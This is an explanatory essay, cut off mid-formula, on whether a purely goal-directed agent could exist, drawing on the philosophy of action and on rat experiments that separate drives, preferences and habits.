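# Habits, preferences and the possibility of a purely goal-directed agent

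## What drives, habits, preferences and norms are, and what the question asks

A purely goal-directed agent would choose only by comparing the futures that its options lead to. Economists and decision theorists often describe people, firms and states as if they chose this way. Actual people and animals also act from bodily need, out of habit and out of regard for what they did before. Philosophers disagree about whether these are makeshifts that a cleverer or better-informed agent would drop, or whether nothing could act at all without some of them.

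### Four explanations of a lunch

Someone sits down to eat at noon. She may be hungry. She may have walked to the canteen without thinking, because she has done so at noon for years. She may have always taken a proper lunch break and regard that as a reason to take one today. Or she may have looked at the afternoon ahead and judged that eating now is best. All four can be true on the same day, so we can tell them apart only by asking what would have kept her at her desk.

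A *drive*, such as hunger, is a motivational state set off by a bodily need or a stimulus. It pushes an agent towards a type of behaviour without representing how good the outcome would be. Drives can produce a lot of useful behaviour. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out the view of the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it could simply feel thirsty.

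The walk to the canteen comes from a *habit*, a disposition built by repetition to respond to a situation in a set way without considering the current value of the outcome. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as putting the kettle on in the morning, biting one's nails, and missing a turning because one carried straight on as usual.

Judging it best to eat now involves a *preference*, a ranking of outcomes that can select an action when combined with beliefs about what each action leads to. Action is *goal-directed* when it depends both on a belief that it will bring about some outcome and on the present value of that outcome. The lecture slides *There Are No Habitual Actions* contrast this with a habitual process, in which reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and an action, and whether the action occurs next time depends on the strength of that link,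 not on how much the agent now values the outcome. Suppose the canteen has started serving food she cannot stand. If she acts on her preference, she will go somewhere else, but out of habit she may join the queue before she remembers. Psychologists run much the same test on rats by making a food unwanted and then checking whether the animals still work for it.

The woman who has always taken a proper lunch is treating her past lunches as a *precedent*, a past action that bears on how to act now in a similar situation. A habit also comes from past actions, but it influences her whether or not she remembers how it began, while a precedent does so only because she takes it as a guide. She can therefore misremember the precedent, dispute it or decide that today is different. If she skips lunch and feels that she has let something slip, she is judging herself against a *norm*, a standard by which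 an action can succeed or fail, or be correct or incorrect, whether or not anyone has stated it. Not acting on a habit isn't by itself a failure in this sense.

### The standard theory of action

Philosophers have mostly modelled action on cases in which someone does what they judge best. The standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls it, holds that something is an intentional action when mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson gave the theory its classic form in 1963. Ferrero's *Intention* illustrates it with an agent in a darkening room who wants the room lit and believes that flipping a switch will light it. Davidson called this combination of a favourable attitude and a belief the *primary reason* for flipping the switch, and held that it both justifies and causes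 the action.

Davidson requires a reason to cause the action because people often have more reasons than they act on. The woman in the canteen may want food and may also want to be away from her desk when a tiresome client rings. Either wish would make sense of her going, but for Davidson, the reason for which she went is the one that caused her to go. The phrase "in the right way" is needed to exclude cases like his example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The climber knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of saying in general what has gone wrong in such cases.

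Habits fit the theory badly. A practised driver or an improvising jazz musician does not work out means to ends, and critics find it clumsy to suppose a separate belief and desire behind every movement. The Stanford entry also lists replies. Beliefs and desires can operate without conscious deliberation, learned movement routines can carry out a goal automatically, and skilled activity usually serves some longer-term aim. These replies explain fairly well the habits that serve what the agent currently wants. They explain less well the missed turning, where the driver wants to reach the dentist and believes the dentist is down the side road, but goes straight on. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, counts habitual behaviour as action. On this view, it is automatic, since it involves no deliberation or trying, but it remains under the agent's control. One could instead say that the driver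 is no longer acting at the moment she misses the turning.

Drives raise a different difficulty. A desire represents a state of affairs, but a drive may represent nothing, and Sterelny has argued that an explanation by drives can sometimes replace an explanation by desires without loss. If this holds for all of an animal's behaviour, the standard theory, read as an account of all agency, implies that the animal never acts. Most people will find that hard to believe of a foraging animal. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that the problem arose because philosophers took human intentional action as their paradigm and then found it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms. A more modest reading confines the theory to intentional agency and allows for simpler kinds. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, for instance, count even a bacterium as an agent, because it keeps itself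 in existence by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. It has no representation of a goal, but it can fail to meet its own needs, so a norm applies to it, though only in a minimal sense.

### Minimal and full agents

*Minimal intentional agents* are well above the bacterium. They represent their surroundings and a goal, and act on those representations without reflecting on them. A *full intentional agent* can also assess its own motives, form plans and act on principles it accepts. O'Brien (2019) illustrates the difference with two examples in *Intentional agency*. A hungry cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog approaching, and retreats to lie in the sun and wait. A hungry child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and stops because she thinks the apple is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong. O'Brien stipulates that the cat retreats out of fear, without judging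 that the dog is a reason to retreat. The child takes something as a reason, sees that she has more than one option, and regards herself as open to criticism.

An agent can have drives and habits without any of the child's abilities, but it seems to need most of them to treat a precedent as a reason. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a full agent also has desires about its own desires, so a person can want to be moved by one motive and not by another. Michael Bratman points to standing policies about which desires to count as reasons. These policies also help unify a person's life over time.

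### Tests for being an agent at all

Daniel Dennett's test for whether something has beliefs depends only on how well its behaviour can be predicted. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics to its material. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will work as designed, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett counts a thing as a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. He applies this stance to people, chess computers and clams, and "more modestly" to thermostats.

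Many readers suspect that the test is too easy, because a thermostat passes it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a *unity condition* to tighten it. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those episodes. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get food" does cover them, so it captures a pattern that the mechanical explanation misses. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism explains everything that talk of wanting 65 degrees explains. The cockroach in Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* would presumably fail too, because hair cells on its head register a gust of air and trigger running, and a belief about predators would add nothing to that explanation.

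Others require an agent to actually have such states. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on a book he wrote with Philip Pettit, List (2021) says an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both together. In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. List and Pettit often use the example of a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright. Pettit explains that it must register each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and adjust its movements to suit. If attributing these states to a system successfully explains its behaviour, List treats that as provisional evidence that the states are real. By this standard some organised groups are agents, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's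 picture of a self-interested, utility-maximising agent better than any human being does.

A system could pass all of these tests and still not control what it does. O'Brien imagines a computer with a goal-like state that its designer installed. When the computer receives certain information, there is an 80% chance that it suppresses that state and a 20% chance that the state goes on to guide its behaviour. The designer has not settled which will happen on a given occasion, and the computer does not seem to settle it either. Chance makes the computer partly independent of its designer but does not give it control. The climber also lacks control, even though the desire that loosened his grip was his own.

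O'Brien also distinguishes the *source* of a causal process from its *site*. If biology or a designer fixed a creature's wants, and its surroundings fix when those wants take effect, then causes pass through the creature and it contributes very little. Defenders of the standard theory answer that the beliefs and desires belong to the agent and guide the movement as it unfolds, and that this is enough. David Velleman disagrees, because a person can disown the desire that moves her. He gives the agent's role to a desire she cannot disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele objects that agents deliberate and decide while desires do not, and that someone who acts on a motive she disowns still acts, though defectively. His second point seems right, since a man who snaps at a colleague and deplores his own temper has still snapped. But it does little to show that creatures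 unable to disown their motives also act.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) grade systems on seven capacities instead of drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, the assignment of expected values to possible behaviours, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to anchor on a reef, scores low overall but still has some claim to being an agent.

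### The pure maximiser

An agent might have some of those capacities to perfection and nothing else. A *pure maximiser* is an agent whose every choice is fixed only by the expected value of the outcomes of its options. Write *h* for everything that has happened to it so far, *P(o | a, h)* for the probability it gives to outcome *o* if it takes option *a*, and *U(o)* for the value it sets on *o*. The expected value of an option is then

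EU(*a* | *h*) = Σ *P(o | a, h)* × *U(o)*,

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Ties aside, the agent takes the option with the highest figure. The history *h* enters only through the probabilities, so the past matters only as evidence. Two quite different pasts that leave the agent expecting the same things from each option lead to the same choice. If the woman in the canteen were a pure maximiser, her earlier lunches would be data about the cooking and about her afternoons. Her hunger would be data too, a sign that she would enjoy eating.

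The definition must restrict what counts as an outcome. If "doing what I did yesterday" could be an outcome with its own value, then an agent that acts purely from habit would be a maximiser, and so would any other agent, given a suitable *U*. Outcomes must be ways the future might go, described without reference to whether the agent has acted consistently with its past.

### Three questions in one

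Whether a purely goal-directed agent could exist depends partly on how much computation it would need. An agent with ten options at each of ten successive steps faces ten billion possible sequences of choices, and ordinary life offers more options and many more steps. Chai and Railton point out that wired-in responses require less thought and work well in recurring circumstances, but are less flexible. An agent with limited resources may therefore have to store some of its answers and reuse them, which begins to look like having habits.

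Another question is whether a pure maximiser could cooperate with others and with its own later self. A promise it made last week gives it no reason to act now except the consequences of keeping or breaking it. Anyone who knows this will rely on the maximiser only as far as those consequences favour keeping the promise. Likewise, if it resolves on Friday to work through the weekend, by Saturday that resolution is only information about what seemed best on Friday. Davidson's early theory offers little help here because, as Ferrero notes, it concentrates on the step from having a reason to acting on it, and leaves out how an intention might guide conduct in the distant future or frame later deliberation.

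A further question is whether the maximiser's behaviour would count as its own action. Some philosophers offer *constitutive arguments*, which try to show that a certain feature is part of being an agent, so that anything without it does not act at all. The tests above can give different results here. A pure maximiser would do better on Dennett's test than any living thing, because his method starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward only where it must. It might do badly on O'Brien's. If a designer supplied *U*, the surroundings supply the evidence and the formula determines the behaviour from these, the maximiser could be no more than a very elaborate site where the behaviour occurs.

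Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A short program can find the best move in every position of noughts and crosses, so a maximiser for a tiny world is easy to build, but this does not show that the program acts. A reasoner too large for anyone to build might still be an agent if it existed. A firm may deal honestly with its customers only because the courts would punish it otherwise, and one can accept this while doubting that the firm is an agent over and above its staff.

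A pure maximiser still has a rule, which is always to take the option with the highest expected value. The rule covers every case, and a choice can fall short of it, so it supplies a norm. Someone with no rule would decide today's lunch one way and tomorrow's another, with no standard by which either decision could be wrong. Christine Korsgaard argues that a person who willed in that way would not be acting, but the argument needs a further step before it applies to the maximiser. That step might be the distinction between conforming to a rule and accepting it. O'Brien's cat does the prudent thing when it backs away from the dog, but it has never accepted a principle of prudence. Similarly, a maximiser's choices could fit the formula every time without the maximiser having accepted it.

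## Rats short of food or salt, and how drives differ from preferences

Hunger usually makes people want food, so people can rarely tell from everyday life whether a drive and a preference are separate. Experimenters can separate the two in rats by changing what an animal's body needs and seeing which parts of its behaviour change immediately.

### Hunger, the lever and the food tray

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the design of an experiment of this kind that the psychologist Bernard Balleine published the same year. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Before training, half of them had eaten the pellets on a full stomach. After training, he let some rats eat freely and kept the others hungry, then returned them all to the lever but gave no pellets. Psychologists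 call this an *extinction test*. Withholding the pellets matters because a rat that ate some during the test could learn how much it now liked them.

Full rats pressed less often than hungry ones only if they had once eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Otherwise, they pressed just as often. Balleine also trained rats when they were full and tested them hungry. The lecture slides *Preference vs Aversion* show that hunger made no difference to their pressing unless they had eaten the food while hungry.

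Rats had to put their heads through a flap to collect pellets from the food tray, and these visits, unlike lever pressing, changed with hunger straight away. Full rats that had only eaten the pellets when hungry kept pressing the lever but stayed away from the tray. Since getting a pellet took both a press and a visit, these rats could work for food that they did not go to collect. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but visited the tray often.

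Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues call the missing step *incentive learning*. The animal has to consume something in a given bodily state to learn its value in that state. Lopez and colleagues looked for the same effect with thirst, training 32 thirsty rats to press for a flavoured drink. The table gives each group's presses as a percentage of those in its last training session.

| Tried the drink before training | Tested | Presses with no drink given | Presses once the drink returned |
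|---|---|---|---|
| when not thirsty | not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| when thirsty | not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| when not thirsty | thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| when thirsty | thirsty | 53% | 85% |

Each group had only eight rats. In the third column, the 40% was statistically reliably lower than the other three figures, which did not differ reliably from one another. The last column confirms that the drink was worth less to rats that were not thirsty, but they had not acted on this until they had tasted the drink while not thirsty.

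In another experiment, 36 thirsty rats could pull a chain for one drink and press a lever for another. Each rat had earlier tried one of the drinks when thirsty and the other when not. Once they were no longer thirsty, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. Both drinks were equally associated with the cage, so the rats must have connected each action with its own drink.

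Illness has a similar delayed effect. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, another set of lecture slides, describes a 1991 experiment in which Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill after they had drunk sugar solution. The rats worked less for the sugar only if they had had it again since the illness. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes recounts a similar experience Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, felt queasy only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he put some in his mouth.

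The value that guides lever pressing often has to be learned. The rat acts on a belief about what the lever brings and on how much it values that outcome, but it may have learned that value when its body was in a different state, so its preference may not match its current hunger.

### The lever that came before salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) found a case in which rats did not need to learn the new value. They fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. One metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a pulse of solution about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever came before sugar solution, and a third came before nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did, so the levers were only signals. After at least 50 pairings, the rats were nibbling the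 sugar lever and turning away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any previous day. They were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not just made them more excitable. The experimenters gave them the salt solution again only after this test, and the rats now showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoying it, such as sticking out their tongues. Once their sodium had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the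 strong solution since the day of the test.

The rats had learned that the lever meant salt. They could not have learned from the experiment that salt was good, because every taste of the solution had been disgusting. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from earlier work to describe what happened:

*Ṽ* = (*r* + log *κ*) + *γV*.

Here *Ṽ* is the present pull of the cue, *r* the value learned from past experience, *κ* the effect of the animal's current state, and *γV* the discounted value of what comes later. In the normal state *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is zero and the learned aversion is unchanged. Salt shortage makes *κ* much larger, which can turn the total positive. But *κ* has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, and the formula doesn't explain how. In their verbal explanation, which is more helpful, the lever revives a memory of how salt tastes, and the rat's present state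 gives that taste a new value.

Byrnes also suggests that the rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, eaten slightly salty feed at those times, and generalised from that. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food its authors know of that can reward or punish an animal depending on the animal's bodily state.

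### Why need changed one response and not the other

*Preference vs Aversion* attributes the difference to the type of behaviour. Bodily states such as hunger act directly only on responses triggered by a stimulus. Balleine counted approaching a food tray as one of these responses, and approaching the salt lever seems to be another. Pressing a lever for food depends on an expected outcome, so it changes only after the rat's preference changes.

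Byrnes puts more weight on time and distraction. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that has pressed for a pellet still has to walk to the tray and open the flap. In his model, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to particular needs, but they receive mostly short-range predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive. A separate estimate of how well things are going reaches further ahead, and it has to be learned from experience.

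He supports this with a simplified account of a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas. Salt water lay behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats the lever opened the salt door while the water door opened by itself, and for the rest it was the other way round. The experimenters later made the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed it equally often, but how much they pressed still depended on their need for salt. An animal acting on a preference for salt would have pressed more if the lever had previously opened the salt door. These rats seem to have had a drive to do something, and to have pressed the lever because it was available.

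### Sterelny on what preferences add

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny asks what preferences could add to thirst, and he begins his answer by contrasting preferences with beliefs. Spurrett explains that, for Sterelny, belief-like states are useful because the outside world can mislead an animal. Some predators copy the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond. An animal does better if it can combine several cues and use the same information for many purposes. The parts of one body, by contrast, gain nothing by deceiving each other, so Sterelny expects signals of bodily need to become clear and reliable enough for drives to work from them directly.

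Sterelny thinks a built-in order of priority can settle conflicts between drives. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post on the book, quotes his view that "the strongest drive determines the action chosen", after which the others have no effect. An agent with preferences can act on the strongest while adjusting its behavior to suit the weaker ones. It can also learn new goals and rank them.

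Drives are poorly suited to goals such as social rank. A primate might rise by winning a fight or by gaining a powerful ally, and these events share no simple sight, sound or smell that a drive could respond to. The animal has to keep track of where each member of its group stands in relation to the others, which takes an abstract representation. Sterelny thinks hominids certainly have preferences and a few other species may, but that even humans do much of what they do without them.

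Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that drives and preferences differ this sharply. A male animal's sex drive aims at an event in the outside world, not just at a lower level of some hormone. Drive-based animals can also acquire new wants. For example, an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark. The claim that only the strongest drive counts seems partly a matter of definition, because eating, for example, adjusts to an animal's other aims.

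Papineau agrees with Sterelny that rats need no high-level reasoning to behave as they do in experiments like Dickinson's. Sterelny explains their behavior by fine-grained drives and learned responses that are sensitive to them. The thirst experiments count somewhat against this explanation. The rats tried the drinks before there was any lever or chain, and that experience later changed how hard they worked for each drink. They ranked the two outcomes and combined that ranking with information about which action led to which outcome. That is enough for a preference, though it is much simpler than planning a move in chess, which Sterelny counts among the clearest cases.

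### A common scale, and when rules beat reflexes

Spurrett objects that bodily signals are harder to interpret than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, and the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the body has to combine many signals to detect whether it is cold. Even with perfect signals, an animal would still have to select a response. A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move, and these options differ in how much energy they use and how dangerous they are.

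Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, grants that fixed priorities sometimes work well. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses eating, which protects the eggs without the slug having to rate them as bad food. Strict priorities, however, rule out trade-offs. If any thirst outranks any hunger, an animal will give up a large meal for a sip of water. A common scale of value lets it weigh the sip against the meal and against the risk of meeting a predator on the way. In one experiment, rats weighed sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain. The experimenters, Shizgal and Conover, concluded that orderly choice *must* use a single scale, while Spurrett claims only that such a scale can make choice more efficient.

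Spurrett uses "preference" more broadly than Sterelny, for any internal state that ranks actions in a situation, whether or not it represents a goal. He suggests that if drives represent how strong a need is, he and Sterelny may partly be describing the same thing. In a later paper he argues that such rankings could have evolved before beliefs. His evidence is a type of learning program that stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it whenever the actual reward differs from the predicted one. The program has no model of what its actions lead to. He cautions that such programs often receive situations already sorted into categories, as when a chess program is given the bishops' positions, while an animal has to do that sorting itself. Stored values of this kind show that an agent can rank actions without beliefs about their outcomes, but they aren't preferences over outcomes.

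Armin Schulz also finds Sterelny's comparison incomplete, because it leaves the benefits and drawbacks of each system unclear. *The benefits of rule following* (Schulz 2013) contrasts creatures that react by reflex with creatures that consult an explicit representation of what they ought to do. A reflex-based creature has to memorise a response for every situation that needs a different one. With twenty foods and five degrees of hunger, that could mean a hundred entries. The rule "eat whatever best makes up the shortage" would replace them all and would also cover a twenty-first food. For a cockroach that only has to run from a gust of air, one reflex takes fewer resources. Schulz accepts that which system is better depends on the case, but he denies that representations always make decisions harder. To apply the rule, though, a creature still needs to know which food best makes up the shortage,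 and Balleine's rats lacked that kind of information.

### Reward as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to derive the value of food, water or warmth from the state of the body. They describe the body at time *t* by a list of quantities, *H<sub>t</sub>*, such as its temperature and glucose level. Each quantity *h<sub>i</sub>* has an ideal level, or set point, *h<sub>i</sub>*\*. Their measure of drive is the overall distance from those set points:

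*D*(*H<sub>t</sub>*) = (Σ |*h<sub>i</sub>*\* − *h<sub>i,t</sub>*|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>.

If an outcome changes the body by *K<sub>t</sub>*, its reward is the amount by which it shortens that distance:

*r*(*H<sub>t</sub>*, *K<sub>t</sub>*) = *D*(*H<sub>t</sub>*) − *D*(*H<sub>t</sub>* + *K<sub>t</sub>*).

The numbers *m* and *n* control how steeply drive grows with need. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal six units short of glucose has a drive of 36. A meal that supplies two units reduces the drive to 16, so the reward is 20. The same meal would give a reward of 8 if the animal were only three units short, and −4 if it were at the set point. If the animal were six units short of both glucose and water, the reward would be only about 11.5. The formula puts different needs on one scale, as Spurrett wants, and gives the same food a different value as the body changes.

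Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, if the animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. The proof depends on discounting because, without it, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much reward as one that ate regularly.

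The model can produce actions before they are needed. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents that learned from the reward formula also came to counter the drop in advance.

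Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, apply the theory to salt. An animal can't measure what a mouthful will do to its blood, so in their model it estimates this from taste. The estimate is partly inborn and partly learned. This would explain why inexperienced rats short of sodium drink lithium chloride as readily as table salt, since the two taste alike to them.

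The formula accounts for salt turning from bad to good, but it doesn't by itself explain the rats' sudden interest in the lever. In the version by Duriez and colleagues, the stored value of an action changes only after the agent has taken it. Such an agent would be like Balleine's lever-pressing rats, which had to taste the food in the new state. To approach the salt lever when it first appears, before tasting anything, an agent must combine its memory of what follows the lever with its present need.

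### Whether preferences need drives

The definition of a preference doesn't require a drive. Pettit's bottle-righting robot could rank upright bottles above fallen ones without having any bodily needs. But the robot's designer would have supplied its ranking, whereas an animal has to get its ranking some other way and adjust it as its bodily needs change. Incentive learning is one way this happens. For example, a rat that eats pellets on a full stomach gets little from them and values them less the next time it is full.

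Feelings may also be needed for a preference to make anyone act. Papineau cites Antonio Damasio's patient Elliott, who had lost normal emotional reactions and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without deciding. Papineau concludes that even a wish to reread *Middlemarch* would not move someone who felt nothing at the prospect. The case is suggestive, but an injury that blunts emotion may also damage decision-making in other ways.

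A stronger claim is that drives supply what preferences are *about*. Homeostatic reinforcement learning would imply this if it were a complete theory of motivation, since all reward would come from returning the body to its set points. The theory could account for wanting to read *Middlemarch* by adding a set point for novels, but a theory that can add a set point for anything explains very little. Papineau's landmark example suggests a better answer, that a drive such as hunger can explain how a preference arose without being what the preference is about. The animal first valued the landmark because it led to food, but now it wants to reach the landmark itself, and will learn other things to get there even when no food follows.

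A pure maximiser, which treats bodily need only as evidence, would have avoided the salt lever if it had only the rats' experience to go on, because every taste of that solution had been bad. It would have approached only if it already thought it very likely that salt was good for a body short of sodium. The rats probably inherited something that has the same effect as this belief, and a maximiser would have to start with the belief or learn it by tasting.

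## Rats that work for food they no longer want

Balleine's full rats kept pressing the lever only until they learned that pellets were worth little to them when they were full. But with enough practice, a rat may keep pressing even after it has learned to dislike the food.

### A hundred presses and five hundred

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made each rat dislike one of the two foods by making it ill with lithium chloride after it ate that food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that this took several pairings of food and illness, so the rats could taste the food again and find that they now disliked it. When the rats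 were later tested with the lever but got no food, those that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

All the rats had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. A simple link between seeing the lever and pressing it cannot explain it either, because the illness did not follow a press and the rats had no new experience of the food during the test. They must have remembered which food the lever brought and acted on how much they now wanted it.

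The following year, Adams varied the amount of practice. Some rats earned 100 pellets by pressing and others earned 500 before he made the pellets repellent. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses cut back. Those with 500 pressed about as often as rats that still liked the pellets, even though they no longer liked the pellets themselves. By the definition used here, their pressing had become a habit. The result is well known, but *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that later experiments with rats have not always reproduced it.

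### Testing belief as well as desire

By Dickinson's two criteria, a goal-directed action depends on representations of what the action causes and of the outcome's current value. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, matches the first to what philosophers call belief and the second to desire. Devaluation tests for the desire by changing what the animal wants, but testing for the belief requires changing what the action achieves.

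Suppose a rat that presses the lever has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in the next second, and a rat that does nothing has no chance. The experimenter then starts giving pellets at the same 5% rate in the seconds when the rat does not press. The benefit of pressing is

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press),

which falls from 0.05 to zero. Food follows a press as often as it did before, and the rat gets more food overall, but it gains nothing by pressing. A rat that presses in order to get food should stop, while a habitual rat should continue for longer. Psychologists call this test *contingency degradation*. In the harsher version that Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe, responding actually prevents a reward.

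Drummond and Niv (2024) connect both tests to an old disagreement in psychology. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn what their actions lead to, so a change in either the food's value or the lever's effect should change their behaviour. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, which contains no information about the food. The evidence from Adams's rats supports Tolman's account for the first hundred presses and Thorndike's by the five-hundredth. A pure maximiser would pass both tests however long it had trained.

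Failing a test is harder to interpret than passing it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that someone who keeps working for an unwanted outcome may have a strong habit or may just be bad at acting on goals. A rat, likewise, might be confused or have forgotten what the lever does. Psychologists therefore need other evidence, such as the effect of practice or of damage to a particular part of the brain, before they can say that a habit is responsible.

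### A planner and a table of stored values

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the effect of practice with ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or program can learn from reward. They propose that the brain has two systems for choosing actions and uses the one whose estimates are more certain.

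One system plans. In the lever task, it learns that pressing the lever drops a pellet into the tray, that visiting the tray then yields the pellet, and that visiting an empty tray yields nothing. It evaluates a press by following these steps to the pellet and using the pellet's current value. The other system relies on stored values, as do the learning programs that Spurrett describes. Those values contain no information about what the reward was.

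The simplest rule for updating a stored value *Q* is

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*),

where *r* is what the latest outcome was worth and *α* is the learning rate. Say that pressing has a stored value of 10 and the pellets become worth 0. The planner's estimate drops to 0 as soon as it takes the new value into account. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value loses a tenth of itself with each worthless pellet, so it goes from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. After *n* pellets it is 10 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is still 1.09 after 21 pellets and first falls below 1 after 22.

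This example treats the press as if it led directly to eating. In the version that Daw and colleagues describe, the model updates the value of pressing from the stored value of the next step, visiting the tray. Worthless pellets therefore have to lower the value of the visit before they can lower the value of the press. If both values start at 10 and the learning rate is again 0.1, the value of pressing stays above 1 until the 38th worthless pellet.

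The rats received no pellets during Adams's test, so the stored value of pressing would fall. It would fall just as quickly in rats that still liked pellets as in rats that found them disgusting, so comparing the two groups shows which system is in control.

Each system is uncertain for a different reason. The planner can learn from limited experience, because one new fact about the tray immediately changes its estimate for every action that leads there. But planning takes a lot of computation, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step adds some error. Looking up a stored value avoids this error, but the value takes more experience to become accurate. Because the task could change, both systems also give old evidence less weight and never become completely certain.

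In the simulations, the planner's estimates were more certain than the stored values early in training. With more practice, the stored value became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while the planner's estimate remained more certain for visiting the tray, which is one step away. The planner also continued to control behavior when the simulated animal had two actions that earned two different foods, because the animal's experience was then spread across more possibilities. Real rats trained with two actions and two foods also still respond to devaluation after extensive practice.

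Brain damage can shift a rat's behavior toward habit or away from it. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still respond to devaluation after training that would normally make them habitual. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, ignore devaluation even after moderate training. Apparently each system can take over when the other is damaged. A single process that slowly grew more rigid would not explain this.

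The account explains a lot with few assumptions, but its explanation of why distance from the food matters is less secure. In the rat data that Daw and colleagues use for visits to the tray, the effect of devaluation was statistically significant only when they combined three groups of animals. Balleine and colleagues also found that devaluation can fail to affect an action even when the action isn't a habit. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution, and then made them ill. The next day the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness did less of the first action too, so the other rats had lacked incentive learning.

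### Habits without stored values

A stored value still ranks one action above another, as a preference does, but the agent no longer consults the outcome that once justified the ranking. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig think that habits don't even contain stored values. In *Habits without values* (2019), they model a habit as a tendency to repeat an action, which grows stronger each time the agent takes that action, whether or not a reward follows.

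In its simplest form, the strength *H* of each possible action changes by the rule

*H* ← *H* + *α*(*a* − *H*),

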